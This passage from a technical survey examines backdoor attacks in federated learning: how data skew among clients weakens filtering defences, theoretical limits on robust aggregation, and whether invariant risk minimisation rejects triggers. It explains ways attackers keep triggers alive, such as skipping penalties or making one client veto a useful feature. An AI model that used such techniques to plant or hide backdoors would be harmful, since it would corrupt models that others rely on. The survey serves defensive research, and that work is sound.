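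Differences among honest clients' data can make a filter much less effective. The defence in *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* filters clients by the averages of their data's internal representations, the values that a network computes on the way to its prediction. In one version, each client reports a single average over all its examples. As the malicious share rose from 15% to 45%, attack success ranged from 2% to 13% with homogeneous clients and from 57% to 74% with heterogeneous ones.

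A version that compares only examples with the target label did much better with heterogeneous clients, at 3% to 11%. A client's overall average depends on its mix of classes, so averaging within one class probably helps by removing much of the variation that label skew causes. This version also requires the server to know or infer the target label, and clients to report more about their data.

Other filters have been less successful. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested several on CIFAR-10 against an attack that concentrates on parameters that honest clients barely update. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the paper reports attack success of 89.3% for Multi-Krum, which averages several mutually close updates, and 68.5% for FoolsGold, which looks for suspiciously similar clients. The paper's own defence held attack success to 1.7%. Results at one skew level do not isolate the effect of skew, but these show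 that a filter can still work under severe label skew.

### Dilution and forgetting

Differences among honest clients' data can also hinder a trigger. A network detects a trigger using weights in several layers, and averaging a malicious client's model with very different honest models can disrupt those weights. Later training on honest data can then overwrite what remains of the backdoor.

Zawad and colleagues found that, under plain averaging, backdoors became less successful as honest and malicious clients' data grew more skewed. They used CIFAR-10 and two datasets from a federated-learning benchmark: FEMNIST, with handwritten characters in 62 classes, and Sent140, with positive and negative tweets. To control the skew, they limited each client to at most $c$ of the dataset's $C$ classes and defined a heterogeneity index

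$$\mathrm{HI} = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}.$$

The index is 0 when clients may have every class and 1 when each has only one. Sent140 has only two classes, so its index can only be 0 or 1, and results on it cannot show a gradual trend.

Zawad and colleagues ran ten tests at each level of skew, changing the malicious clients' data each time. Half the clients in each round were malicious, and half the examples in their training batches carried the trigger. As skew increased, the median attack success rate fell and results varied more from run to run. They suggest that clients with few classes learn the features of those classes so strongly that the trigger's features become noise by comparison.

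But their experiment did not vary honest heterogeneity alone. They chose the malicious clients at random from the same skewed population, so the attackers' own data also became less varied. This could explain much of the drop, because another of their experiments found that the attackers' mix of classes matters a great deal. They measured how far it was from the overall mix by

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k},$$

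where $O_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the attackers' data and $E_k$ its share overall. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 84% at a distance of 0, 33% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.9. On FEMNIST it fell from 91% to 24% over the same range.

For comparison, a client with equal numbers of images from five of CIFAR-10's ten classes has a distance of 1.0. Ordinary skew can therefore create a mismatch as large as the ones that defeated the attack in this test. The comparison is only approximate, because several malicious clients with different classes may together come closer to the overall mix.

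The protection also depended on when a malicious client used its trigger examples. Attack success fell as skew increased if the client spread the examples through local training. If the client used them only at the end, attack success was higher and changed much less with skew, because no clean batches followed to overwrite the trigger before the client reported its update.

Evidence that later rounds erase a trigger is harder to interpret. Zawad and colleagues made each client wait a minimum number of rounds before the server could pick it again, which spaced out the malicious updates. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 83% with a wait of 10 rounds, 23% with 20 and 11% with 50. On FEMNIST, the rates were 87%, 16% and 14%. Forgetting would produce this pattern, but some other part of the set-up must have changed along with the wait. They describe 200 clients taking part 20 at a time, so a client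 cannot wait 20 or 50 rounds between turns unless the server picks fewer clients per round.

Heterogeneity can also slow forgetting. In the linear example with full local training, once the attackers leave, the trigger's weight drops to 0 in one round if all eight honest clients have noisy examples of the feature, but it falls by a quarter per round if only two do.

### Later measurements of label skew

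More recent experiments that kept the attack fixed mostly had the opposite result to Zawad and colleagues' experiments. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) compared i.i.d. clients with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10. With the Dirichlet split, attack success rose for almost all triggers tested, by 4.86% on average. Training also fluctuated more and reached slightly lower accuracy, which the paper suggests made the model more vulnerable.

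This increase is small and comes from a single comparison, and the attack differs from the one Zawad and colleagues used. The two studies do not establish whether label skew helps or hinders a trigger when the server simply averages.

The picture is clearer when the server uses a defence:

- *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) varied $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10 under one defence. Attack success was highest with the most skewed data, and most of the improvement came before $\alpha$ reached 1.
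- *FedBAP* (2025) used BadNets, with its fixed pixel pattern, on CIFAR-10 at three levels of skew. Most existing defences lost both accuracy and protection as skew increased, while the paper's own defence stayed effective.
- *MARS* (2025) tested $\alpha$ at 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 10 and found the same gradual decline overall. One defence, FLDetector, did worse on nearly i.i.d. data. The attack in this test adjusts itself to avoid detection, however, and the paper suspects that it needed to alter its updates less when clients were alike.

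Even the defence in *Defending the Edge* weakened when clients' data differed most. Average success across eight attacks was 1.7% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.9% at 0.2 and 7.6% at 0.1. Most of the last increase came from three attacks, which succeeded 13% to 19% of the time. All four of these papers also proposed a new defence, so the failures they report for older defences deserve some caution, but they consistently found that defences weakened as clients' data differed more.

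Skew also makes outcomes less predictable. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, the standard deviation of attack success was 17.3 percentage points when $\alpha$ was 0.1 and between 2.9 and 7.8 points when $\alpha$ was 0.4 or more. Zawad and colleagues found that skew also increased the spread in attack success when no defence was used. A single run under strong skew is therefore poor evidence that a defence works.

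More malicious clients do not always make an attack much stronger. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) ran two existing attacks on a sentiment dataset with 5,600 clients. Raising the malicious share from 0.1% to 1% changed the results only modestly at every skew level, from $\alpha = 0.01$ to 100. Zawad and colleagues also found no clear relation between attack success and the number of malicious clients when the total number of trigger examples was fixed.

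### When inputs with the same label look different

All of these experiments varied the mix of labels. In *DoBlock*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Tan, Li and colleagues instead tested clients whose inputs look different even when their labels are the same. They call this domain skew, and it is a form of feature skew. One of their datasets, Digits, combines four collections of digits, including handwriting, house numbers from street photographs and synthetic images. The other, PACS, contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

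Tan and colleagues argue that variation among honest clients' data defeats filters because honest updates no longer form a compact group. To illustrate this variation, they plotted the representations of images in two dimensions. The ten digits of MNIST, which come from one source, formed separate clusters. When all four sources were combined, the images of just two digits overlapped without clear clusters. The plot shows that the data are varied, but not how a filter would treat the resulting updates.

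The main tests used 20 simulated clients, five for each source or style. Two of every five were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data carried the trigger and the target label. Training lasted 200 rounds, and the attack was active in the last 100. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success, averaged over the four kinds of data, for one attack that used a fixed pixel pattern.

| Method | Digits: clean accuracy | Digits: attack success | PACS: clean accuracy | PACS: attack success |
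|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 99.4% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.4% | 98.6% | 80.8% | 100% |
| FLAME (clustering and added noise) | 76.2% | 95.9% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 78.7% | 99.4% | 80.6% | 77.3% |
| FoolsGold | 60.7% | 80.6% | 78.5% | 48.2% |
| Multi-Metrics (several distance measures) | 79.2% | 33.4% | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| MASA (unlearning tests on each model) | 62.2% | 34.9% | 77.6% | 12.0% |
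| FLTrust (comparison with trusted server data) | 11.9% | 100% | 15.2% | 100% |
| DoBlock | 90.2% | 0.7% | 92.3% | 2.2% |

No older defence combined low attack success with good accuracy on both datasets. Protection also varied widely between clients, which the averages obscured. Multi-Metrics held attack success to 3.1% on MNIST digits but allowed 51.6% on house numbers, so one client could be much less protected than another.

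Feature skew made these defences unreliable, but some still worked on particular datasets. Against an attack that splits the trigger among several clients, Multi-Metrics allowed a success rate of only 1.4% on Digits but 99.9% on PACS. FLAME showed the reverse pattern, with 94.3% on Digits and 7.0% on PACS.

FLTrust's 100% attack success rate is a different kind of failure, because the model's accuracy was only 11.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. A model that has collapsed and gives every input the target label will have a 100% attack success rate whether or not it has learned the trigger.

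Tan and colleagues also tested the two parts of the attack separately. With plain averaging, adding the trigger without changing labels gave an attack success rate of 1.4% on Digits and 3.8% on PACS. Changing labels without adding the trigger gave 10.2% and 22.0%, and doing both gave at least 99.4%. They attribute the result from changing labels alone to the model treating natural features as triggers. A simpler explanation is that the many false labels made the model predict the target label more often for any image, which would also explain why clean accuracy fell by 6 and 12 points compared with no attack.

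DoBlock avoids the filtering problem by changing what the clients share. Each client keeps its own classifier out of the average and shares only a small module that adjusts the style of the input, such as its contrast or texture. A malicious classifier therefore cannot directly alter an honest client's model. Tan and colleagues say the shared module cannot learn to associate a trigger with a label, but clients train it partly on classification loss, so label information does reach it. The low attack success is good evidence that little gets through in these tests, but it doesn't prove that nothing can. The method also gives up the single shared model, and its accuracy fell when the same data were divided among more clients.

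The study does not establish how much of the older defences' failure was due to feature skew, because its main comparisons do not include a run of the same attack without feature skew. The clients also had different mixes of labels, from a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 40% of them were malicious.

Label skew and feature skew probably both make filtering harder by spreading out honest updates. A server can largely correct for label skew by comparing clients within a class, as the experiment with internal representations suggests, but this cannot correct for feature skew, because inputs within a class also differ between clients. Feature skew also affects whether honest clients' data contain anything like the trigger. None of the studies discussed here varied the two kinds of skew separately under one attack, so their relative importance is unknown.

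### A limit on every aggregation rule

A better filter could improve on these results, but only to a limited extent. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when honest clients' data differ, no method can guarantee the best model for them, however long it trains, because a client with unusual data and a client pretending to have such data can send identical updates.

Ten clients train a model with one parameter $w$. Eight have the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and two have the loss $\tfrac12 (w-5)^2$, which is lowest at 5. If all ten are honest, their average loss is lowest at $w = 1$. If the last two are malicious and only pretend to have that loss, the average loss of the eight honest clients is lowest at $w = 0$. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must return the same value. Choosing $w = 0.5$ minimises the worst-case harm, leaving the honest clients'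 average loss 0.125 above its minimum in either case.

To state the general result, let $F_H$ be the average loss of the honest clients $H$, and let $\zeta^2$ bound how much their gradients differ:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \big\| \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w) \big\|^2 \le \zeta^2 .$$

If a share $\rho$ of equally large clients is malicious, then for any method there are losses on which its excess honest loss is at least

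$$\frac{\rho\,\zeta^2}{8\mu},$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. (The paper's proof prints 4 in place of 8, but its construction gives 8.) Doubling either the malicious share or $\zeta^2$ doubles this floor. It vanishes when there are no malicious clients or when the honest clients' gradients are identical.

A related limit applies within a single round. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure an aggregation rule by its squared error in estimating the average honest update, relative to the variance of the honest updates. They show that no rule can guarantee a ratio below

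$$\frac{\rho}{1 - 2\rho} .$$

This is one third when 20% of clients are malicious and 2 when 40% are. The trimmed mean comes close to the limit when few clients are malicious, while the median and Krum have worse guarantees. Allouah and colleagues improve such rules by first replacing each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours. This brings several of the rules within a constant factor of the limit but cannot remove it.

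The share of malicious clients that a method can tolerate also falls as honest clients diverge. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the difference between honest gradients grow with the size of their average, replacing the bound $\zeta^2$ with $G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$. No method can then guarantee any finite error unless

$$\rho < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} .$$

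With $B = 0$, fewer than half of the clients may be malicious, which is the usual honest-majority requirement. With $B^2 = 2$, fewer than a quarter may be. In a test on MNIST where each client had only one digit, all four robust rules tested failed to converge once more than a quarter of clients were malicious. The attackers reversed the sign of their updates to ruin the whole model, and did not try to plant a backdoor.

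Under these limits, no method has a guarantee once $B^2$ reaches 0.5 if 40% of clients are malicious, as in Tan and colleagues' study. If half are malicious, as in Zawad and colleagues' main test, no method has a guarantee at any value of $B^2$. A defence may still work against a particular attack in those conditions, because the limits describe the worst case.

However, the limits concern the honest clients' loss, which a backdoor may hardly affect, so whether the floor is above zero does not determine whether a trigger succeeds. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the floor can disappear in a model with so many parameters that a single setting minimises every honest client's loss. At that setting all honest gradients are zero, so they no longer differ, and with few enough malicious clients a suitable robust rule can reach a minimum of the honest clients' loss.

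But a model that large can have many such settings, and some may contain a backdoor. When the linear model's trigger feature is always 0 on honest clients, every value of its weight is optimal for them, including the value of 2 that the malicious clients' data favour. A model that is optimal for the honest clients may therefore obey the trigger or ignore it.

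## Would invariant risk minimisation reject a trigger?

When several models perform equally well for the honest clients, their average loss cannot show which of them respond to a trigger. Invariant risk minimisation uses differences between environments instead. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), without attackers in mind. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) bases a defence on treating triggers as spurious features. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests adapting invariant feature learning to defend against backdoors, and notes that only a few studies had treated backdoors as spurious correlations.

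If each client serves as an environment, invariant risk minimisation rejects a trigger that appears in honest clients' data without predicting the label, but accepts one that is absent from their data.

### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $c$, which turns the features into a prediction. They look for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

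Suppose half of all photographs show cows and half show camels. In one country, grass appears behind 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels. In another, the figures are 90% and 10%. If $\Phi$ records only the background, the best classifier gives a grassy photograph an 80% chance of showing a cow in the first country and a 90% chance in the second. No single classifier is optimal in both, so a representation that satisfies the principle must leave out the background. It can keep the animal's shape if shape predicts "cow" equally well in both countries.

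Write $R_e(c \circ \Phi)$ for the average loss in environment $e$ when the classifier $c$ works on the features from $\Phi$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,c}\ \sum_e R_e(c \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c \in \arg\min_{c'} R_e(c' \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

This is a two-level problem, because checking one candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier for it in each environment. To avoid the inner search, Arjovsky and colleagues let $\Phi$ produce the final score itself and reduce the classifier to a single multiplier $c$, which stays at 1. Their practical method, IRMv1, then minimises

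$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dc} R_e(c\,\Phi) \Big|_{c=1} \right)^{2}\, \right].$$

The derivative measures whether the loss in environment $e$ would fall if all the scores there were scaled slightly up or down. If neither change would lower the loss, the penalty for that environment is zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalties relative to ordinary accuracy.

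For the usual losses, the optimal classifier returns the average label among inputs with the same representation. A representation therefore satisfies the invariance principle if each of its values has the same average label in every environment where that value occurs. A value that occurs in only one environment meets this condition automatically.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a task they made from MNIST's handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, but gave 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other the wrong colour. In the test environment, 90% had the wrong colour.

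| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a model that relied mainly on colour, which predicted the label correctly for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Compared with that model, the IRMv1 model's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on the training images and 50 points higher on the test images. The IRMv1 model still used colour a little, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this was because there were few examples at the extremes of the score.

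Every image in this experiment has a colour, so each environment contains evidence about how well colour predicts the label. Honest clients' data contain such evidence about a trigger only if the trigger appears in them.

### A trigger that honest clients see as noise

The earlier ten-client federation shows how the penalty works on a trigger. Two clients are malicious, the trigger is the only feature, and $\Phi(x) = wx$. Changing the multiplier $c$ has the same effect as rescaling $w$, so the slope in the penalty is $-w\,u(w)$, where $u(w)$ is the client's update. The penalty is therefore

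$$w^2\,u(w)^2 .$$

When the feature is unit-variance noise on honest clients, their update at $w = 2$ is −0.303. The slope is 0.606, so each honest client's penalty, the square of the slope, is about 0.37. The malicious clients' penalty is 0 because 2 is the best weight for their data. The two-level objective also rejects the feature. The best weight is 0 on honest clients and 2 on malicious ones, so they share an optimum only if the representation leaves the feature out.

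The table gives the weight that minimises the sum of all ten losses and penalties. For comparison, it includes a useful feature with $m = 1$ on all ten clients, and the same feature after one client has reversed its relation to the label.

| Feature | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, noise on honest clients | 0.345 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Trigger, always 0 on honest clients | 2 | 2 | 2 |
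| Useful feature on all ten clients | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Useful feature, reversed by one client | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

A strong penalty thus suppresses the trigger in the first row almost completely, but most of this effect comes from the malicious clients' own penalties. At a small positive weight $w$, larger scores would reduce their loss, so the slope on their data is about $w/2$, compared with only about $w^2/4$ on honest clients' data.

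An attacker that controls its clients' training can leave the penalty out. When only the eight honest clients apply it, the weight falls from 0.345 under ordinary training to 0.24 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.14 at $\lambda = 100$. The tenfold increase in $\lambda$ reduces the weight by less than half.

### A trigger that honest clients never see

If the trigger feature is 0 in every honest example, every weight on it is optimal for the honest clients, so their penalty is always zero. The malicious clients' best weight of 2 is then optimal for all clients, and the feature satisfies the invariance principle exactly. Using the feature also lowers the malicious clients' average loss from 0.69 to 0.36, so a model that uses it achieves a lower value of the objective.

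In the table, this trigger has the same weights as the useful feature, and no value of $\lambda$ separates them. The method compares the best classifiers of different environments, and an environment without the feature does not restrict how a classifier treats it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found a related failure with coloured digits whose colour was strongly correlated with the label and the environment. As these correlations grew stronger, both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation became more likely to fit spurious features. A trigger found only on malicious clients is an extreme case, because its presence reveals that an example came from a malicious client.

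Gradient descent may fail to reach the weight of 2. At $\lambda = 10$, the objective has a local minimum at about 0.14, and training that starts from zero can get stuck there. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that their objective is non-convex and therefore sensitive to the starting point. This gives no real protection, because the barrier consists of the malicious clients' own penalties, and they can remove it by leaving those penalties out. The same barrier also applies to the useful feature in the table.

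In practice, a trigger feature can be noise in some of an honest client's examples and 0 in the rest. In the phishing data that Wang and colleagues used, for example, the attacker's trigger was a reputation score that was 0 for most emails. If the feature is noise in 1% of each honest client's examples and 0 in the rest, the honest update shrinks by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10,000, to about 0.00004 at $w = 2$. Even if the malicious clients compute their penalties faithfully, $\lambda$ then has to exceed roughly 2,000 before a weight near zero gives a lower total than a weight near 2.

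Because the penalty squares the slope, its total also depends on how these examples are distributed among the honest clients. If the feature is noise in a quarter of all honest examples and the eight honest clients share those examples equally, their penalties at $w = 2$ add up to 0.18. If two clients hold them all, the total is 0.73. Concentrating the examples therefore makes the total penalty four times as large, whereas under plain averaging with full local training it helped the trigger.

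### One client can veto a useful feature

In the last row of the table, one malicious client labels its data so that the useful feature has $m = -1$. The best weight is then −2 on that client and 2 on the other nine. Because the principle requires a common optimum in every environment, it excludes the useful feature. At $w = 2$, the malicious client's penalty is 4 and the other nine clients have none.

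Under plain training the weight falls only from 2 to 1.1, but with $\lambda = 10$ it falls to 0.09, about the same as for the trigger that appears as noise. In both cases, the feature predicts the label on some clients and fails on others. The objective does not take into account how many clients are on each side, so a single client can suppress a feature that the model needs on all the others.

The theory behind invariant risk minimisation does not cover a client that deliberately mislabels its examples, whether to plant a trigger or to make a useful feature look unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ in many ways, but they require the average label to depend on its causes in the same way in every environment, apart from changes in noise. Deliberate mislabelling breaks this condition.

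Differences between honest clients can also cause invariant risk minimisation to reject a useful feature. In the linear model, the best weight for a feature with mean $\pm m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is $2m/\sigma^2$. If one hospital's scanner measures a useful feature with variance 1 and another's with variance 4, the best weights are 2 and 0.5 for $m = 1$. No weight is optimal at both hospitals, although the feature indicates the same label at each. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) shows that noise that differs between environments can also make related penalties fail, including one that compares the variance of gradients.

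Label skew has a similar effect. Suppose the useful feature has $m = 1$ and variance 1 on two clients, but label 1 makes up 50% of one client's data and 90% of the other's. The value $x = 0$ is equally likely under either label, so the probability of label 1 at that value is 50% on the first client and 90% on the second.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) states the general result for anti-causal problems, in which the label causes the input, as a film's genre shapes its plot summary. If label frequencies differ between environments, generally no single predictor minimises the loss in all of them. A predictor trained on an invariant representation can still be nearly optimal if the frequencies differ only a little, but in the federated experiments described earlier they often differ a lot.

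The environment can also affect the label directly, for instance when reviewers in different places apply different standards. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) argues that enforcing invariance in such cases may remove information useful for prediction. It proposes modelling the environment's effect explicitly, which can give better predictions. But if some clients are malicious, modelling each environment's effect could also preserve the attacker's false labels.

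Defences against backdoors therefore usually relax the principle by checking whether most clients push a parameter in the same direction, instead of requiring every client to have the same optimum. The two hospitals pass this weaker test because both have a positive best weight. The test also prevents one malicious client from blocking a feature that the others agree on.

### Too few environments

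Even without a veto or a missing feature, invariant risk minimisation can fail to reject spurious features when there are few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses this problem using normally distributed features much like those in the trigger example. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the others, called environmental features, have means that change between environments.

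The result for linear models depends on whether there are more environments than environmental features. If there are, every representation that satisfies the constraint ignores the environmental features, barring degenerate cases. Otherwise, if the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the objective.

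This can rescue a trigger that honest clients see as noise. Suppose the trigger $a$ has mean $\pm 1$ on the two malicious clients, depending on the label, and mean 0 on the eight honest ones. Another feature, $b$, has the reverse pattern, so it predicts the label on honest clients and is noise on malicious ones. Both have variance 1. On its own, neither feature has the same best weight on all clients. But their sum has mean $\pm 1$ and variance 2 on every client, so its best weight is

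$$\frac{2 \cdot 1}{2} = 1$$

on all ten. The sum satisfies the principle, and its IRMv1 penalty is zero. A model that uses it gives the trigger a weight of 1, although eight clients out of ten have data that speak against the trigger alone.

The ten clients here have only two different distributions, and a client whose distribution matches another's adds no further constraint. If $b$ had mean $\pm 1$ on four honest clients and $\pm 0.5$ on the other four, the best weight for the sum would be 1 on some clients and 0.5 on others, so the principle would exclude the sum. Differences among honest clients' data make filtering harder, but they can help here by ruling out such coincidences.

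The number of environments a neural network would need is hard to estimate, because the environmental features in photographs or text are hard to count. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect these features to far outnumber the environments in complex data. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the problem. They call that theorem pessimistic, because two environments were enough for the coloured digits.

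### Nonlinear models

Adding environments may not help when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. It almost exactly matches the desired model on the training data, and its penalty is tiny. But it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different test environment.

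In a simplified version of their theorem, all environmental features have variance 1. If there are $d$ of them, the share of training inputs on which the constructed model departs from the invariant one is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d \cdot \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon - 1)^2)}{8}\right),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets how far the well-behaved region extends around each environment. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about 4 in a million. The failure then requires a test environment whose mean lies more than 14 units from each training environment's mean and from its mirror image.

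If the test environment also reverses the spurious relations strongly enough, the model can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs. This high error rate requires the training environments to be similar enough that one ordinary classifier makes reasonable use of the environmental features in all of them.

The theorem proves that such a model exists and incurs almost no penalty, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. They also cite an argument that invariant risk minimisation has an advantage over ordinary training only where environments overlap substantially.

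This reply is less reassuring for backdoors, because an attacker can choose trigger inputs that lie far from the honest clients' data. Like a backdoored model, the constructed model behaves correctly on almost everything in the training environments and differently in a region where they have few examples to expose it. In the backdoor case, training on the malicious clients' data also pushes the model towards that different behaviour.

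### The penalty is weaker than the principle

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all of a model's scores would lower the loss. The full principle allows any change to the classifier, so it imposes more conditions. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a two-bit task. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1. The first input bit differs from $Y$ with probability 0.1 in every environment. The second differs from $Y$ with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in another and 0.9 in the test environment.

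The second bit is like colour in the coloured digits. A model that follows the full principle ignores it and predicts ±0.8 from the first bit alone. But a model can use both bits and still satisfy the rescaling condition in each training environment, because overconfident predictions for some inputs can offset underconfident ones for others. Kamath and colleagues solved for the best model of each kind under squared loss, with no error from limited samples.

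| Method | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full principle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rescaling condition only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical condition therefore generalised worse than no condition. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments, and that IRMv1 has the same problem. But with the probabilities from the original coloured digits, the rescaling condition and the full principle select the same model.

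The failure affects the models' confidence but not their decisions. All three predict the sign of the first bit, so they have the same accuracy in every environment. Attack success rate depends on which label a model predicts, so a difference in confidence would not by itself create a backdoor. But the failure does show that a small IRMv1 penalty is poor evidence that a model has stopped using a spurious feature.

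Limited data cause a further problem. Kamath and colleagues point out that a predictor that is invariant across true distributions may not be invariant across samples from them, and they call the method extremely fragile to sampling. In the linear model, where the useful feature has a true best weight of 2, the weight that best fits a client's own 100 examples would typically differ from 2 by about 0.4. Exact agreement is therefore impossible even among honest clients whose data come from one distribution, and a very large $\lambda$ would penalise the useful feature for chance differences.

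Recent work has not closed the gap. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) again concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit by relying on spurious features. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the training distributions to imitate a more diverse set of environments. *DivIL* (2025) examines the opposite error, over-invariance, in which the method discards features that are invariant. It attributes this error to a shortage of diverse environments and to the crude way in which penalties such as IRMv1's enforce invariance.

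### Tests on ordinary data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how well invariant risk minimisation and eight other algorithms work in practice, and concluded that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art. The tests used seven image datasets, each made up of several domains such as photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings per algorithm, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks.

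Much of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's argument concerns how researchers choose settings such as $\lambda$. A value that works well on the training domains may favour spurious features, and choosing the value on the test domain uses information that a real system would not have. They therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings. A server defending against an unknown trigger has the same difficulty, because it has no trigger examples on which to tune $\lambda$.

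Their ordinary training also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, by between 0.8 and 2 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from using a larger network than most earlier work did on two of those datasets. The comparison among their own nine implementations is fairer.

These datasets are only a partial guide to how invariant risk minimisation would handle triggers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all of them except the coloured digits, the domain changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. Ordinary training loses little there by pooling the data. Malicious clients do change the labels, as happens in the coloured digits, but none of the benchmark's domains comes from an attacker trying to mislead the model.

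Later results support this distinction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on text and finds that invariant methods gave little benefit when the environments were natural categories, such as genres, but did better when researchers built environments that differed in how often a known bias occurred.

Grunenwald and colleagues then ran a controlled test on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created a misleading shortcut in three ways, by adding words that depended on the label, adding words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and selecting texts in which a feature matched the label. In the first version, the added word agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none in the test environment. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and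 shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data.

This is good evidence that IRMv1 can reject a shortcut when the environments reveal it, but the conditions were favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so their test does not address the objections about nonlinear representations. They also used one main shortcut and two environments, a combination for which the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues predicts success. In more realistic tests with actors' names, which can carry useful meaning, Grunenwald and colleagues found that they had to adjust the strength of the penalty carefully.

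Neither these tests nor the coloured digits include a shortcut that is missing from one environment, as a rare trigger is from honest clients' data. Artificial environments would not necessarily supply the missing examples. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) creates environments from a single dataset by reweighting its examples, and can then identify the causal predictor under assumptions about how the data arise. But reweighting an honest client's examples cannot produce a correctly labelled blue-liveried aeroplane if the client has none.

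## How can invariant features be learned when clients do not share data?

Testing whether a feature is invariant requires comparing environments, but in federated learning each client has data from only one. A client whose photographs show grass behind 80% of its cows cannot tell from its own data that the figure is 90% elsewhere. The server could compare the two figures, but it has no photographs. Clients therefore have to send something that makes the comparison possible, and a malicious client can falsify whatever it sends.

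Clients can train with IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimisation, without sharing data or representations. Its objective sums one loss and one penalty per client, and each client can calculate both from the shared model and its own data. The server then only has to average the results. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) states that invariant risk minimisation requires such sharing, but this is not true of IRMv1.

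*Learning Personalized Causally Invariant Representations for Heterogeneous Federated Clients* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a distributed version of invariant risk minimisation as a baseline. One of its datasets was WaterBird, in which most water birds appear on water backgrounds and most land birds on land. In the least favourable test setting, the baseline reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for federated averaging.

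This version relies on every client to apply its own penalty. The trigger keeps more of its weight when malicious clients omit the penalty, as the ten-client example showed.

### Sending representations to the server

Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021), in *Towards Causal Federated Learning for Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*, move the penalty to the server. Their method, CausalFed, works in four steps:

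1. The server sends a model to a set of clients.
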